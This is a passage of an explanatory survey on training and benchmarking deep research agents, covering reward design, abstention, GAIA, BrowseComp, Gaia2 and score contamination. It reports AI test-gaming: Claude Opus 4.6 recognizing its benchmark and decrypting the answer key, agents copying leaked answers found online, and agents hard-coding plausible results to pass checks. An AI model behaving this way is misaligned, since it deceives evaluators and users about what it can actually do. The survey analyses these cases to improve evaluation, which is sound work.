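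### Practicing on the live web or a copy

Training a model on the live web can require many tool calls. At each training step, DeepResearcher made 16 attempts at each of 256 questions, with up to 10 tool calls per attempt, or up to 40,960 calls in total. Its developers, Zheng and colleagues, used 50 servers to handle the requests and reused search results for up to seven days. Some websites blocked requests or returned irrelevant pages. According to Alibaba, such faults make it hard to tell whether an attempt failed because of the model or its tools.

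A fixed collection avoids these problems. Alibaba tested its methods on a copy of Wikipedia, where rewards rose much as they did on the real web, and then used the real web for final training. *LiteResearcher* (2026) argues for a larger simulation that copies the structure of the web but isolates training from the web's faults. Xie and colleagues used the live web but saved every result, so that an agent whose query closely resembled an earlier one received the earlier query's results.

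Zheng and colleagues argue that training on the real web is essential. Their main evidence is that their agent, DeepResearcher, beat R1-Searcher, which was trained on a local collection, by 7.2 points on Bamboogle. But some of the gap may come from the test conditions, because R1-Searcher searched only Wikipedia and always read the first three results, while DeepResearcher could open any page.

Xie and colleagues collected scores that give some support to the worry about fixed collections. OpenResearcher, whose training data came from an offline collection, scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, which is also offline, but 26.3% on BrowseComp. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 44.5% on BrowseComp-Plus and 43.4% on BrowseComp. The two agents started from different models, so the training environment may not be the only cause of the difference.

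### Open models in 2026

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large general-purpose model, scored 83.4% on BrowseComp, the highest of the open models in Pang and colleagues' comparison. Their own Glasseeker-9B scored 61.6%, well above Tongyi DeepResearch, which has more than three times as many parameters. They write in the abstract that Glasseeker-9B beats leading proprietary agents on almost all tests, but in their results table it trails GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on BrowseComp, and newer proprietary models score far higher.

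The main change in Glasseeker's training is how it handles compaction, which breaks a long run into segments that each start with a different summary. Only the final answer is rewarded, so Pang and colleagues give all segments the same advantage and weight each by its share of the text the model wrote. If they averaged each segment separately, every token in a 1,000-token segment would count nine times as much as one in a 9,000-token segment. Standard reinforcement learning without compaction lowered the BrowseComp score from 55.5% to 47.0%. Adding compaction brought it back to 55.0%, and the full method reached 61.6%.

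Other developers have focused on earlier stages. According to *HyWe* (2026), MiroThinker-1.7's developers added mid-training on planning and on reasoning over accumulated context, while XYZ-Aquila-mini's developers improved the training data and the scaffold. Agents-A1 was trained on long tasks from several fields. With known sources of leaked benchmark answers blocked, XYZ-Aquila-mini scored 65.9% on BrowseComp and Agents-A1 58.3%.

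### Rewards for reports

Reports have no answer key, so developers use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model or program checks. Xie and colleagues arrange the criteria in a tree. For a task with checkable facts, each criterion at the end of a branch gets 0 or 1, and the scores combine into a total *s* between 0 and 1. The reward also depends on *f*, the share of checkable citations that support their claims:

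*R* = 0.75*s* + 0.25*fs*

If *s* = 0.8 and half of the citations hold up, the reward is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. If all of them hold up, it is 0.8. A failed task (*s* = 0) gets a reward of *R* = 0, however good its citations are.

Xie and colleagues found it difficult to get a judge to distinguish good open-ended reports from bad ones. When the judge marked each criterion as unmet, partly met or met, about half of the scores were close to the maximum. When it compared each report with one by a stronger model, it rated nearly every report worse. Their final method grades both reports together and divides the new report's score by the sum of the two scores. For example, a report that scores 0.72 against a reference that scores 0.80 has a share of 0.72 / 1.52 = 0.474 and receives a reward of 0.5. A share of at least 0.5 receives a reward of 1, and a share below 0.425 receives 0.

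To compare this approach with training on short answers, Xie and colleagues applied it to the model family that Tongyi DeepResearch is built on. Their version did worse than Tongyi DeepResearch on BrowseComp (37.0% against 43.4%) but better on DeepResearch Bench (45.3 against 40.5) and on Mind2Web 2, which requires answers with supporting citations (28.6% against 16.7%). The rubric rewards may not fully explain the better reports, because the model also imitated reports that GPT-5.2 had polished. In a separate test of the training stages on their 35-billion-parameter model, imitation alone lowered report scores, while reinforcement learning raised them substantially but slightly reduced the GAIA score.

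The choice of scoring criteria can also encourage padding. The reward in *Dr.Credit* (2026) gives 70% of its weight to a rubric, 15% to citations, 5% to the number of searches and 5% to the report's length. More searches and longer reports earn a higher reward, up to a cap on each.

### Lucky guesses

An outcome reward is the same for every correct answer, however the agent reached it. Suppose the metropolitan area of B in the census example had only 21,200 people. An agent that compared this figure with B's 2010 town population would calculate growth of 14.6% and still correctly answer "town A". It would receive the full reward, and the update would make it more likely to trust an unchecked snippet next time. Since successful runs often contain errors, this could happen many times during training.

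Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, tested whether rewarding evidence would help. They break each question into separate facts. A fact counts only if the agent names the people or things involved, cites pages that support it, and connects it to the final answer through other supported facts. The reward is

*R* = 0.7*o* + 0.3*oe*

where *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *e* is the share of facts that count, divided by the highest share in the group. The researchers compared this with two alternatives, including a process reward, which gives credit for intermediate progress. In this case, the process reward gave wrong attempts partial credit for finding some of the hidden names. All versions began with the same 30-billion-parameter model after imitation, and practiced with a context limit of 64,000 tokens.

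| Training | BrowseComp, 64,000 tokens (%) | BrowseComp, 128,000 tokens (%) | GAIA, 128,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 | 20.5 | 50.8 |
| Outcome reward | 16.0 | 18.9 | 51.1 |
| Outcome reward, with partial credit for wrong attempts | 13.1 | 18.5 | 55.3 |
| Outcome reward, with credit for evidence | 17.9 | 24.8 | 56.3 |

The outcome reward helped at the length used in training, but at twice that length the model did slightly worse on BrowseComp than after imitation alone. Giving credit for evidence produced the best results in every column, but the model can still learn from lucky guesses. If two of eight attempts are right, one fully supported and one with no evidence, their rewards are 1 and 0.7. The resulting advantages are +2.10 and +1.30, so the update still favors the guess, but less strongly.

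Richer feedback sometimes adds little. In *CAFE* (2026), feedback on whole trajectories raised a 7-billion-parameter model's BrowseComp-Plus score to 7.7%, compared with 6.8% for GRPO.

### Learning to say "not found"

A plain outcome reward gives zero both for a wrong answer and for admitting that the search failed. A guess with even a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than answering "not found".

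*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. Both had instructions to say "I don't know" if they could not solve a question. On 80 questions, training raised the number of right answers from 33 to 41, but wrong answers also rose, from 32 to 36, and "I don't know" responses fell from 15 to 3. The sample is small, but the change is what we would expect from rewarding correct answers. Zheng and colleagues did observe DeepResearcher declining to answer when it had not found enough information, so outcome training does not always remove this behavior.

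*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) makes abstaining a separate final action, so it can be rewarded differently from a wrong answer. The right size for the abstention reward is hard to set. Liu and colleagues first gave 0.5 for "I don't know" whenever no attempt in the group was right, and the model began to give up on hard questions. The group-relative formula helps explain why. If two of eight attempts abstain and six are wrong, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.217, so abstaining has an advantage of +1.73. Two right answers in place of the abstentions would have had the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the smaller reward in such a group.

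The revised method mostly withholds the reward for abstaining until accuracy stops improving. Even then, it applies the reward only if the attempts gave few different answers, which suggests that the model has stopped exploring. Across four question sets, the method raised a combined measure of accuracy and precision by 15.8 points on average. But if any attempt in the group is right, even by luck, every attempt that said "I don't know" still loses the reward.

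## What do GAIA and similar short-answer tests measure?

A GAIA score, like an outcome reward, depends only on the final answer. Researchers from Meta, Hugging Face and the AutoGPT project published the test in November 2023. Of two later tests, BrowseComp asks for facts that are much harder to find, and Gaia2 puts the agent in a simulated phone, where messages arrive and deadlines pass while it works.

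### GAIA's questions

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions, each with one short answer: a number, a few words or a list. Some questions come with a file, such as a spreadsheet, an image or a recording. The researchers published the answers to 166 questions for developers to practice on and withheld the other 300 answers for a public leaderboard. They sorted the questions into three levels by how many steps and tools a person needed.

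| Level | Questions | Typical work | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | No tools, or one tool and up to 5 steps | How many people enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, according to the NIH website? | 90 |
| 2 | 245 | About 5 to 10 steps and several tools | How far is the ice cream in this photo above or below the US butterfat standard, as given on Wikipedia in 2020? | +4.6 |
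| 3 | 75 | Any number of steps and tools | Starting from a NASA photo of two astronauts, who in the smaller one's astronaut group spent the least time in space, and how many minutes? | White; 5876 |

The boundaries between levels are loose. The clinical trial question is at Level 1, even though the person who wrote it recorded eight steps. An agent may also take a different route from that person's.

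Mialon and colleagues wrote some questions and gave them to paid annotators as examples for writing more. Each question needed an answer that did not appear on the web in plain text and would not change over time. Two other annotators then answered each question independently. Of 623 new questions, 68% passed this check as written, but only 47% of those at Level 3 did. The researchers corrected or removed the questions that failed. A typical faulty question depended on a web page without specifying which version to use. Many GAIA questions therefore include more detail than a person normally would, such as "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020".

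### How the scoring works

The instructions tell the agent to finish with a number, as few words as possible, or a list separated by commas. They rule out abbreviations, and also units and articles unless the question asks for them. The scoring program then normalizes the agent's answer and the key, which means it removes small differences in form, and checks whether they match:

score = 1 if *N*(answer) = *N*(key), and 0 otherwise

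The normalization *N* depends on whether the key is a number, text or a list. In the paper's examples, "$89706.00" matches the key "89706.00", and "Orange, White" matches "orange, white". Answers get no partial credit, so an agent that names the right astronaut but gets the minutes wrong scores zero.

Suppose a question asks which of the two towns in the census example grew faster, and that town A is called Saint Alder and town B is called Port Bryn. The program would score these invented answers as follows:

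| Submitted answer | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saint Alder | 1 | It is identical to the key. |
| saint alder | 1 | Normalization ignores capital letters. |
| St. Alder | 0 | The key spells out "Saint". |
| Saint Alder, because it grew by 15.0% | 0 | The key contains only the name. |
| Port Bryn | 0 | It is the wrong town. |

The third and fourth agents found the right town but score the same as the fifth. One of the paper's examples asks where a collection of insect specimens ended up. The page that GPT-4 found gave the city as "St. Petersburg", but GPT-4 wrote "Saint Petersburg", which matched the key. If it had copied the page's spelling, it would probably have lost the point despite finding the right city.

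The advantage of this strictness is that no human or model has to judge the answers, so the same answer always gets the same score. An agent is also much less likely to guess correctly than on a multiple-choice test.

### Why the questions are easy for people

In 2023 most developers of AI tests were looking for questions that people found harder. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 34.5% for people without specialist training. Yet it often failed at simple tasks that took several steps. Mialon and colleagues argued that an AI must handle such tasks as robustly as an average person to reach general intelligence.

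Easy tasks also let a reader without expert knowledge follow the agent's reasoning and see where it went wrong. Since the answer is not written down anywhere, an agent normally has to complete the steps to get it. The researchers compare this to "proof of work" puzzles in computing, which take a lot of effort to solve but very little to check.

GAIA's human baseline is 92%, the score of the annotators who checked its questions. They took an average of 6.8 minutes per question at Level 1 and 17.7 minutes at Level 3. All of them lived in the United States, and most had at least a bachelor's degree.

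The researchers calculated this baseline in a way that favors people. They counted a question as valid only if at least one of its two checkers gave the same answer as its writer, and they measured human accuracy only on valid questions. A sound question that both checkers got wrong therefore did not count against the human score, which could not have fallen below 50%. A score of 92% means that on about 16% of the valid questions, one of the two checkers was wrong. New people taking the finished test would probably score slightly lower.

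### From 15% to 93%

The best AI system in the 2023 paper, GPT-4 with plugins (add-ons for tasks such as browsing and calculation), answered 15% of the questions correctly. This was a generous estimate, because the researchers picked suitable plugins for each question by hand. On Level 2 questions, AutoGPT, an early agent that chose its own tools, did worse than GPT-4 without tools. The researchers also typed the questions into a search engine and looked for the answer on the first page of results. They found it for 7.4% of Level 1 questions and for none at the other levels.

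| | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, 2023 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 92 |
| GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-4 without tools, 2023 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | – |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4, 2023 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | – |
| CustomGPT.ai, June 2026 | 97.85 | 91.82 | 87.76 | 93.36 |

OpenAI's deep research agent scored 67.36% on GAIA in February 2025 with one attempt per question. According to Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, it scored 72.57% when OpenAI combined 64 attempts at each question into a consensus answer. By April 2026, two entries on the official leaderboard were tied for first at 92.36%. One of them, from Alibaba Cloud, combined models from six different families, so its score cannot be credited to any one model.

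As of late July 2026, CustomGPT.ai, which sells AI agents to businesses, had the top entry on the official GAIA leaderboard, submitted on 3 June. The entry correctly answered 281 of the 301 questions now in the test set, or 93.36%. The leaderboard lists its Level 3 score as 87.76%, which would be 43 of 49 questions. The company reports 44, or 89.80%, and only that figure fits the total of 281.

GAIA's maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the questions with public answers because it was "no longer informative". They still accept entries for the test set, whose answers are private.

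### What a score above 92% shows

CustomGPT.ai's agent got 281 of the 301 test questions right, only about five more than a person would at the human annotators' success rates. Nearly four of those five come from Level 1, the easiest level, and the agent and the annotators are equal at Level 2. The agent's score has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points in either direction. The leaderboard also shows only each entry's best run, which tends to score higher than a typical one. The result is good evidence that the agent matches the annotators on questions like these, but weak evidence that it is better.

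Matching them is still a large change from 2023, when no system could answer any Level 3 question. The answers are private and hard to guess, so a score this high suggests that the agent can usually complete a task with many steps and reach an exact result.

It is less clear how well the result carries over to other work. *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that a small team developed for GAIA over five months and that runs on existing models such as Claude and Gemini. The scaffold repeatedly checks the agent's decisions and has seven ways to fetch a web page in case some fail. Another agent with equally good models could do much worse. GPT-5, for example, scored only 62.8% in Hugging Face's open agent. The company cautions that passing the human baseline does not make its agent generally better than people.

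GAIA also covers only part of what people do with research agents. All of its questions are in English, and many depend on English web pages. Some need no web search, such as one that asks for a restaurant chain's total food sales from a spreadsheet. An agent may have to click through websites, but it never has to fill in a form or book anything.

### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

BrowseComp mainly tests search. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), it has 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, science, politics and entertainment. The question writers made sure that another person could not answer each question within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent failed to answer it.

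These questions are hard to answer, but the answers are easy to check. Suppose a question asks for a novel from the 1990s whose author once worked as a lighthouse keeper and whose first translator later became a judge. No page lists novels by these facts, so an agent might have to consider hundreds of candidates. Someone who has the title can check every clue in a few minutes. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes how the developers of BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions, wrote the questions by working backward from the answers, much as developers do when they generate training questions.

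The ten-minute check shows that BrowseComp's questions are too hard to answer quickly, but not how many people could answer them with more time. It is therefore not a human baseline like GAIA's 92%, and a high BrowseComp score does not mean that an agent searches better than a patient person would.

The released version of OpenAI's deep research agent answered 51.5% of the questions in 2025, and newer models have passed 90%. The single-agent scores below for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. R&D World (2026) took the Claude Mythos 5 scores from Anthropic's system card, and Steel.dev lists the others.

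| Model | Reported | One agent (% correct) | Several agents (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 77.9 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 91.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5 | – |

The top four single-agent scores are within 1.1 points of each other. A score of 91% on 1,266 questions has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the order of these four models could easily be due to chance. One of them, Kimi K3, is an open model, which suggests that very high scores no longer require a closed model.

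The setups also differ. Steel.dev reports that Claude Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens per question, with compaction at 200,000, and that another Claude model graded the answers. A model grader can accept "St. Alder" for "Saint Alder", which GAIA's grading program would reject, but it can also make mistakes.

As scores approach the maximum, BrowseComp becomes less useful for comparing the best models, which may be why Anthropic has begun to report other tests. The search section of its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 omits BrowseComp. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores on a different search test, WANDR, of 82.1% for the new model and 68.7% for its predecessor. That gap is much larger than the differences among the leading models on BrowseComp.

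BrowseComp mostly measures whether an agent can keep searching productively when the obvious queries fail. That skill is useful for research, but few people describe what they want in deliberately obscure clues. Someone who wants to know about a novel normally gives its title. The hard part is then more likely to be deciding which sources to trust and what to include, which BrowseComp doesn't test.

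### Gaia2: a task that changes during the run

GAIA and BrowseComp don't test how an agent handles important events that happen while it is working. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that includes such events. The agent operates a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a taxi service. The clock keeps running while the model reasons, and new events can arrive at any moment.

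Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios. People wrote 800 of them, and the other 320 are modified versions of some of those, with either added faults and distractions or other agents in charge of some apps. Unlike GAIA, Gaia2 mostly grades actions rather than short answers. A verifier checks the actions that change something, such as sending a message or moving an appointment, against a list of required ones. It also checks whether they came in a valid order and on time. The agent isn't penalized for how much it reads. On 450 runs that people had labeled, the verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging on its own.

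The table shows the share of scenarios that three models completed with a simple ReAct scaffold, averaged over three runs.

| Ability | Example | GPT-5, high reasoning (%) | Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or under | 69.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| Search | Find the city where most of the user's friends live | 79.6 | 60.6 | 57.7 |
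| Ambiguity | Ask for clarification if a request is unclear or impossible | 51.9 | 27.3 | 18.1 |
| Adaptability | Change the calendar if a friend suggests another time | 40.4 | 42.1 | 17.5 |
| Time | Order a taxi if colleagues don't reply within three minutes | 0.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Noise | Finish a task despite tool errors and irrelevant events | 35.4 | 31.2 | 20.4 |
| Working with agents | Get information from agents that control the apps | 17.9 | 32.5 | 20.4 |
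| Overall | | 42.1 | 37.8 | 25.8 |

GPT-5 failed every timed scenario, largely because it was slow. When the researchers stopped the clock while it reasoned, its score rose from 0% to 34.4%. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 completed 5.2% of the timed scenarios with the clock running, but its overall score fell to 18.2%. According to Froger and colleagues, an average annotator could solve every task, though more slowly than the models.

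These scores probably understate what agents can do now, because all the entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* date from September 2025, before the release of any model in the BrowseComp table.

Gaia2's results for ambiguity and noise are more relevant to deep research agents than its results for timed tasks and search. Research agents often receive vague requests and have to work with tools that fail, but they rarely face a three-minute deadline, and Gaia2's search tasks involve a phone's contents rather than the web. GPT-5 did far worse on ambiguity and noise than on search. GAIA could not have shown the weakness with ambiguity, because its developers tried to remove every ambiguous question.

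### What a final answer leaves out

GAIA grades only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns full marks, as it does with an outcome reward. Mialon and colleagues decided not to grade the process because many routes can lead to the same answer and there is no simple way to score them. Teams that enter the leaderboard can choose to attach the agent's reasoning.

A GAIA entry only has to give each question's number and an answer, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's sources. Many questions name the source to use, so the agent doesn't have to choose between sources that disagree. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that real users tend to ask less precise questions, and that a useful assistant would then cite its sources or rely on the most trustworthy one. They left this out because it is hard to evaluate.

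Like the outcome reward, GAIA scores an admitted failure the same as a wrong answer. When GPT-4 had no web access, it answered the question about insect specimens with "Unable to provide" and scored zero, the same score a made-up city would get. A false answer can lead a user to a bad decision, which is worse than having to look elsewhere after an honest failure.

The scores give little information about cost. CustomGPT.ai spent about $7,000 on running models over five months, but this covers all its experiments, not just the winning run. If Claude Opus 5 used its full budget of 10 million tokens on one BrowseComp question, it would cost about $50 at the standard input price. Discounts for repeated text would lower that figure, and the higher price of output would raise it. Froger and colleagues recommend reporting success per dollar. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking and GPT-5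 with low reasoning had almost the same accuracy (34.8% and 34.6%), but Claude was much faster and cost about three times as much.

The largest omission from short-answer tests is open-ended questions. A request to compare the evidence for two medical treatments has no single right answer, so tests like Perplexity's DRACO score the response with rubrics that cover accuracy, breadth, presentation and citations. The scores then depend on which model applies the rubric. Anthropic notes that changing this model can move DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the systems stays the same.

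## What can make a benchmark score misleading?

The answers to many tests are on the web, so a research agent can find them during the test and score well without doing the research. Scores also depend on the scaffold, how many attempts the developer allows, and whether the answer key is right.

### Finding the answers online

Search-time contamination happens when an agent finds a benchmark's questions or answers online during the test. In ordinary data contamination, they are already in the model's training data.

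In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They checked whether the agents' sources included copies of these tests on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0–1.2% in SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% in GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, then found a different one in a copy of the test and submitted that instead.

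The affected questions might simply have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. The effect on a whole test is much smaller:

inflation = *c*(*a* − *b*)

Here *c* is the share of questions affected, *a* is the accuracy on those questions with the leak, and *b* is the accuracy on them once the leak is blocked. If the 15% drop means percentage points, leaks added about 0.034 × 15 = 0.5 points to scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

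Leaks can matter more on BrowseComp. Pang and colleagues tested five open models with and without safeguards that blocked known sources of answers. They counted a run as leaked only if the agent sought material related to the benchmark and a language model confirmed that the content the agent retrieved closely matched the question.

| Model | Leaked runs (%) | Accuracy on leaked runs, then with leaks blocked (%) | Overall accuracy, then with leaks blocked (%) |
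|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8, 51.9 | 71.3, 70.8 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0, 76.2 | 64.2, 64.1 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9, 75.4 | 70.2, 69.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1, 62.2 | 68.6, 65.9 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6, 46.5 | 63.4, 58.3 |

For Agents-A1, the formula gives 0.112 × (91.6 − 46.5) = 5.1 points, which is enough to change a ranking. Pang and colleagues' own model, Glasseeker-9B, scored 61.6% with the safeguards on, lower than Agents-A1's first score but higher than its second.

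Frequent leaks do not always inflate a benchmark score by much. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, one of these sets, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. Pages that contained the answer reliably helped the agent, but search results that only pointed to the benchmark and pages that contained a question without its answer did not. On MedQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 7.7% of the time before it found a page with the answer and 89.7% of the time afterward, though the researchers counted a missing provisional answer as wrong.

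Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions they used from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and its score on those with no sign of contamination (20.8%), but the two groups may differ in difficulty. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2.0 points. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so there was little room for the leaks to raise its score.

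Developers usually respond to leaks by blocking sites and search terms. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) block every Hugging Face page, reject searches that name the benchmark, and remove results that repeat the question or reveal the answer. This works only for leaks that the filter can recognize. Some benchmark developers put a marker string in their files so that others can detect copies, but Han and colleagues found copies with the marker removed. A fixed document collection, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, gives researchers more control because they can check its contents before the test.

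Filters can't remove what a model learned in training. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching, compared with an average of 1.5% for a group of smaller open models. GPT-5.5 may have learned the questions or just many facts. Either way, it could guess an answer and use the web only to confirm it, which is easier than the search BrowseComp is supposed to require.

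### Recognizing the test

Han and colleagues warned in August 2025 that more capable agents might get past simple encryption of a benchmark's answers. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had done so during a BrowseComp run. It recognized which test it was taking, decrypted the answer key and used it, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

Anthropic revised the model's scores after improving its method for detecting "unintended solutions", its term for a category that can also include ordinary leaks. It found 11 among the answers from its team of agents. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, eight of the answers were still right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. It found three more among the single agent's answers and marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%.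 Each revision amounts to three of the 1,266 questions. Marking all 11 of the team's answers wrong would have lowered its score to 85.94%, so the score depends on how flagged answers are handled as well as how many there are.

The incident barely changed the score, but it weakens the assumption behind blocklists that agents find leaked answers by accident. An agent that identifies the test it is taking can search for the answers deliberately and try other ways to get them if one is blocked. GAIA's maintainers prevent this by keeping the answers to its test set off the web. Developers who use a test with public answers have to inspect the agent's trajectories as well as use a blocklist.

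### Different scaffolds, different scores

A score depends on both the model and the scaffold, although headlines usually credit the model. To separate their effects, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built a shared system for testing agents and used it for 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The leaderboard's results page, *GAIA Benchmark*, now covers two scaffolds on 165 of GAIA's public questions. They are Hugging Face's open deep research agent and a general-purpose agent built for the leaderboard.

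| Model | Reasoning effort | Hugging Face's agent | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | – | 50.3%, $110 | 49.7%, $74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 37.0%, $415 | 56.4%, $131 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | High | 35.8%, $114 | 64.2%, $122 |
| o4-mini | Low | 47.9%, $81 | 58.2%, $73 |
| o4-mini | High | 55.8%, $185 | 54.5%, $59 |

GPT-4.1's two scores differ by a single question. With high reasoning effort in both scaffolds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.8% for $114 with Hugging Face's agent and 64.2% for $122 with the general-purpose agent, so the scaffold explains the gap in accuracy but saves no money at that setting. Another run with Hugging Face's agent scored 37.0% for $415, but it used less reasoning, so comparing it with the 64.2% run doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. The leaderboard has only one run of each combination, so the smaller differences in the table could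 be chance, but a gap of 28 points on 165 questions is far too large for that.

More reasoning raised o4-mini's score in one scaffold and lowered it in the other. Across all their tests, Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Differences between scaffolds can affect a score more than leaks do. Chen, Yuan and colleagues list a published BrowseComp score of 75.5% for Agents-A1, while Pang and colleagues measured 63.4% in their own scaffold before blocking anything. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on version 2510 of xbench-DeepSearch, the two papers give 90.0% and 68.0%, respectively.

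Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the logs of three other benchmarks for shortcuts, and checked a sample by hand. On AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, they found eight cases of agents finding the test's answers on Hugging Face or in a paper. Some agents also did better by guessing from common patterns than by searching. On two scientific programming tests, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the checks. The scaffold of one customer service agent included real test questions in its worked examples, which the researchers discovered only after paying for the runs. They did not inspect the GAIA logs, so it is unclear how many of the scores in the table involve shortcuts.

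### One attempt or several

Pass@1 is the chance that a single run gets the right answer, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs does. If every run had the same independent chance *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.495, pass@4 would be 93.5%. Real gains can still be large, but they are smaller than this because runs tend to fail on the same questions. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5-mini four times per question and compared ways of choosing among the answers. Its own method splits the question into separate conditions, checks each answer against them, and picks the answer that meets the most. The last column below is calculated from how often this method chose a right answer when at least one of the four was right.

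| Test | One run (%) | Majority vote of four (%) | FineVerify's choice of four (%) | Pass@4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 49.5 | 49.5 | 60.5 | 61.0 |
| DeepSearchQA | 70.5 | 72.0 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 45.0 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 66.0 |
| GAIA, search questions only | 76.6 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 90.6 |

Pass@4 measures whether any of four answers is correct, but a user without the answer key can't tell which one to trust. Comparing one agent's pass@4 with another's pass@1 is therefore misleading. FineVerify's scores are fairer because the method chooses an answer without seeing the key, but they still describe a system that uses more compute than a single run. For example, GPT-5-mini reached 70.0% on BrowseComp-Plus with 16 runs.

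Retries raise a similar problem. The larger Bathys model scored 80.49% on BrowseComp when it checked its own run and tried again if the check failed. Without this step, it scored 75.5% on a sample of 200 questions. The question sets differ, so retries may not explain the whole gap. Most of the rival scores in the same table come from other developers' reports, each with its own rules.

Reporting the best of several complete runs also raises a score. If an agent had an 85% chance of answering each of GAIA's 301 test questions correctly, its score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the best of five runs would average about 87.4%. Real agents probably gain less, since they get some questions right or wrong almost every time. Reporting the average and the number of runs avoids this problem.

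Over time, a developer who can check every change to a scaffold against public answers will tend to keep changes that happen to suit those particular questions. Hiding the answers makes this harder, though a team can still learn something from repeated submissions to a leaderboard.

The name beside a score can also mislead. Alibaba Cloud's GAIA entry combined several models, and so do some agents on the Princeton leaderboard. These agents use a second model, such as GPT-4o for images, but appear only under their main model's name.

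### Changing pages and wrong answers

The live web changes between test runs. A page that an answer depends on can disappear, and search engines can rank it differently or show it only in some countries. New pages can also make a benchmark easier. When Han and colleagues limited Perplexity's agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Some of the later pages probably discussed or copied the questions, although others may only have contained useful information.

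Chen and colleagues, who built BrowseComp-Plus, could assemble full evidence for only 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. They dropped 137 questions because they could not collect some of the pages, 124 because OpenAI's o3 supplied no usable evidence, and 175 because the questions failed a human check. The most common reason for failing the check was that the pages did not support every clue and annotators could not fill the gaps with a reasonable amount of searching. The share of dropped questions is not an error rate for BrowseComp, because the questions are hard to research by design and failing to find the evidence does not show that it is gone.

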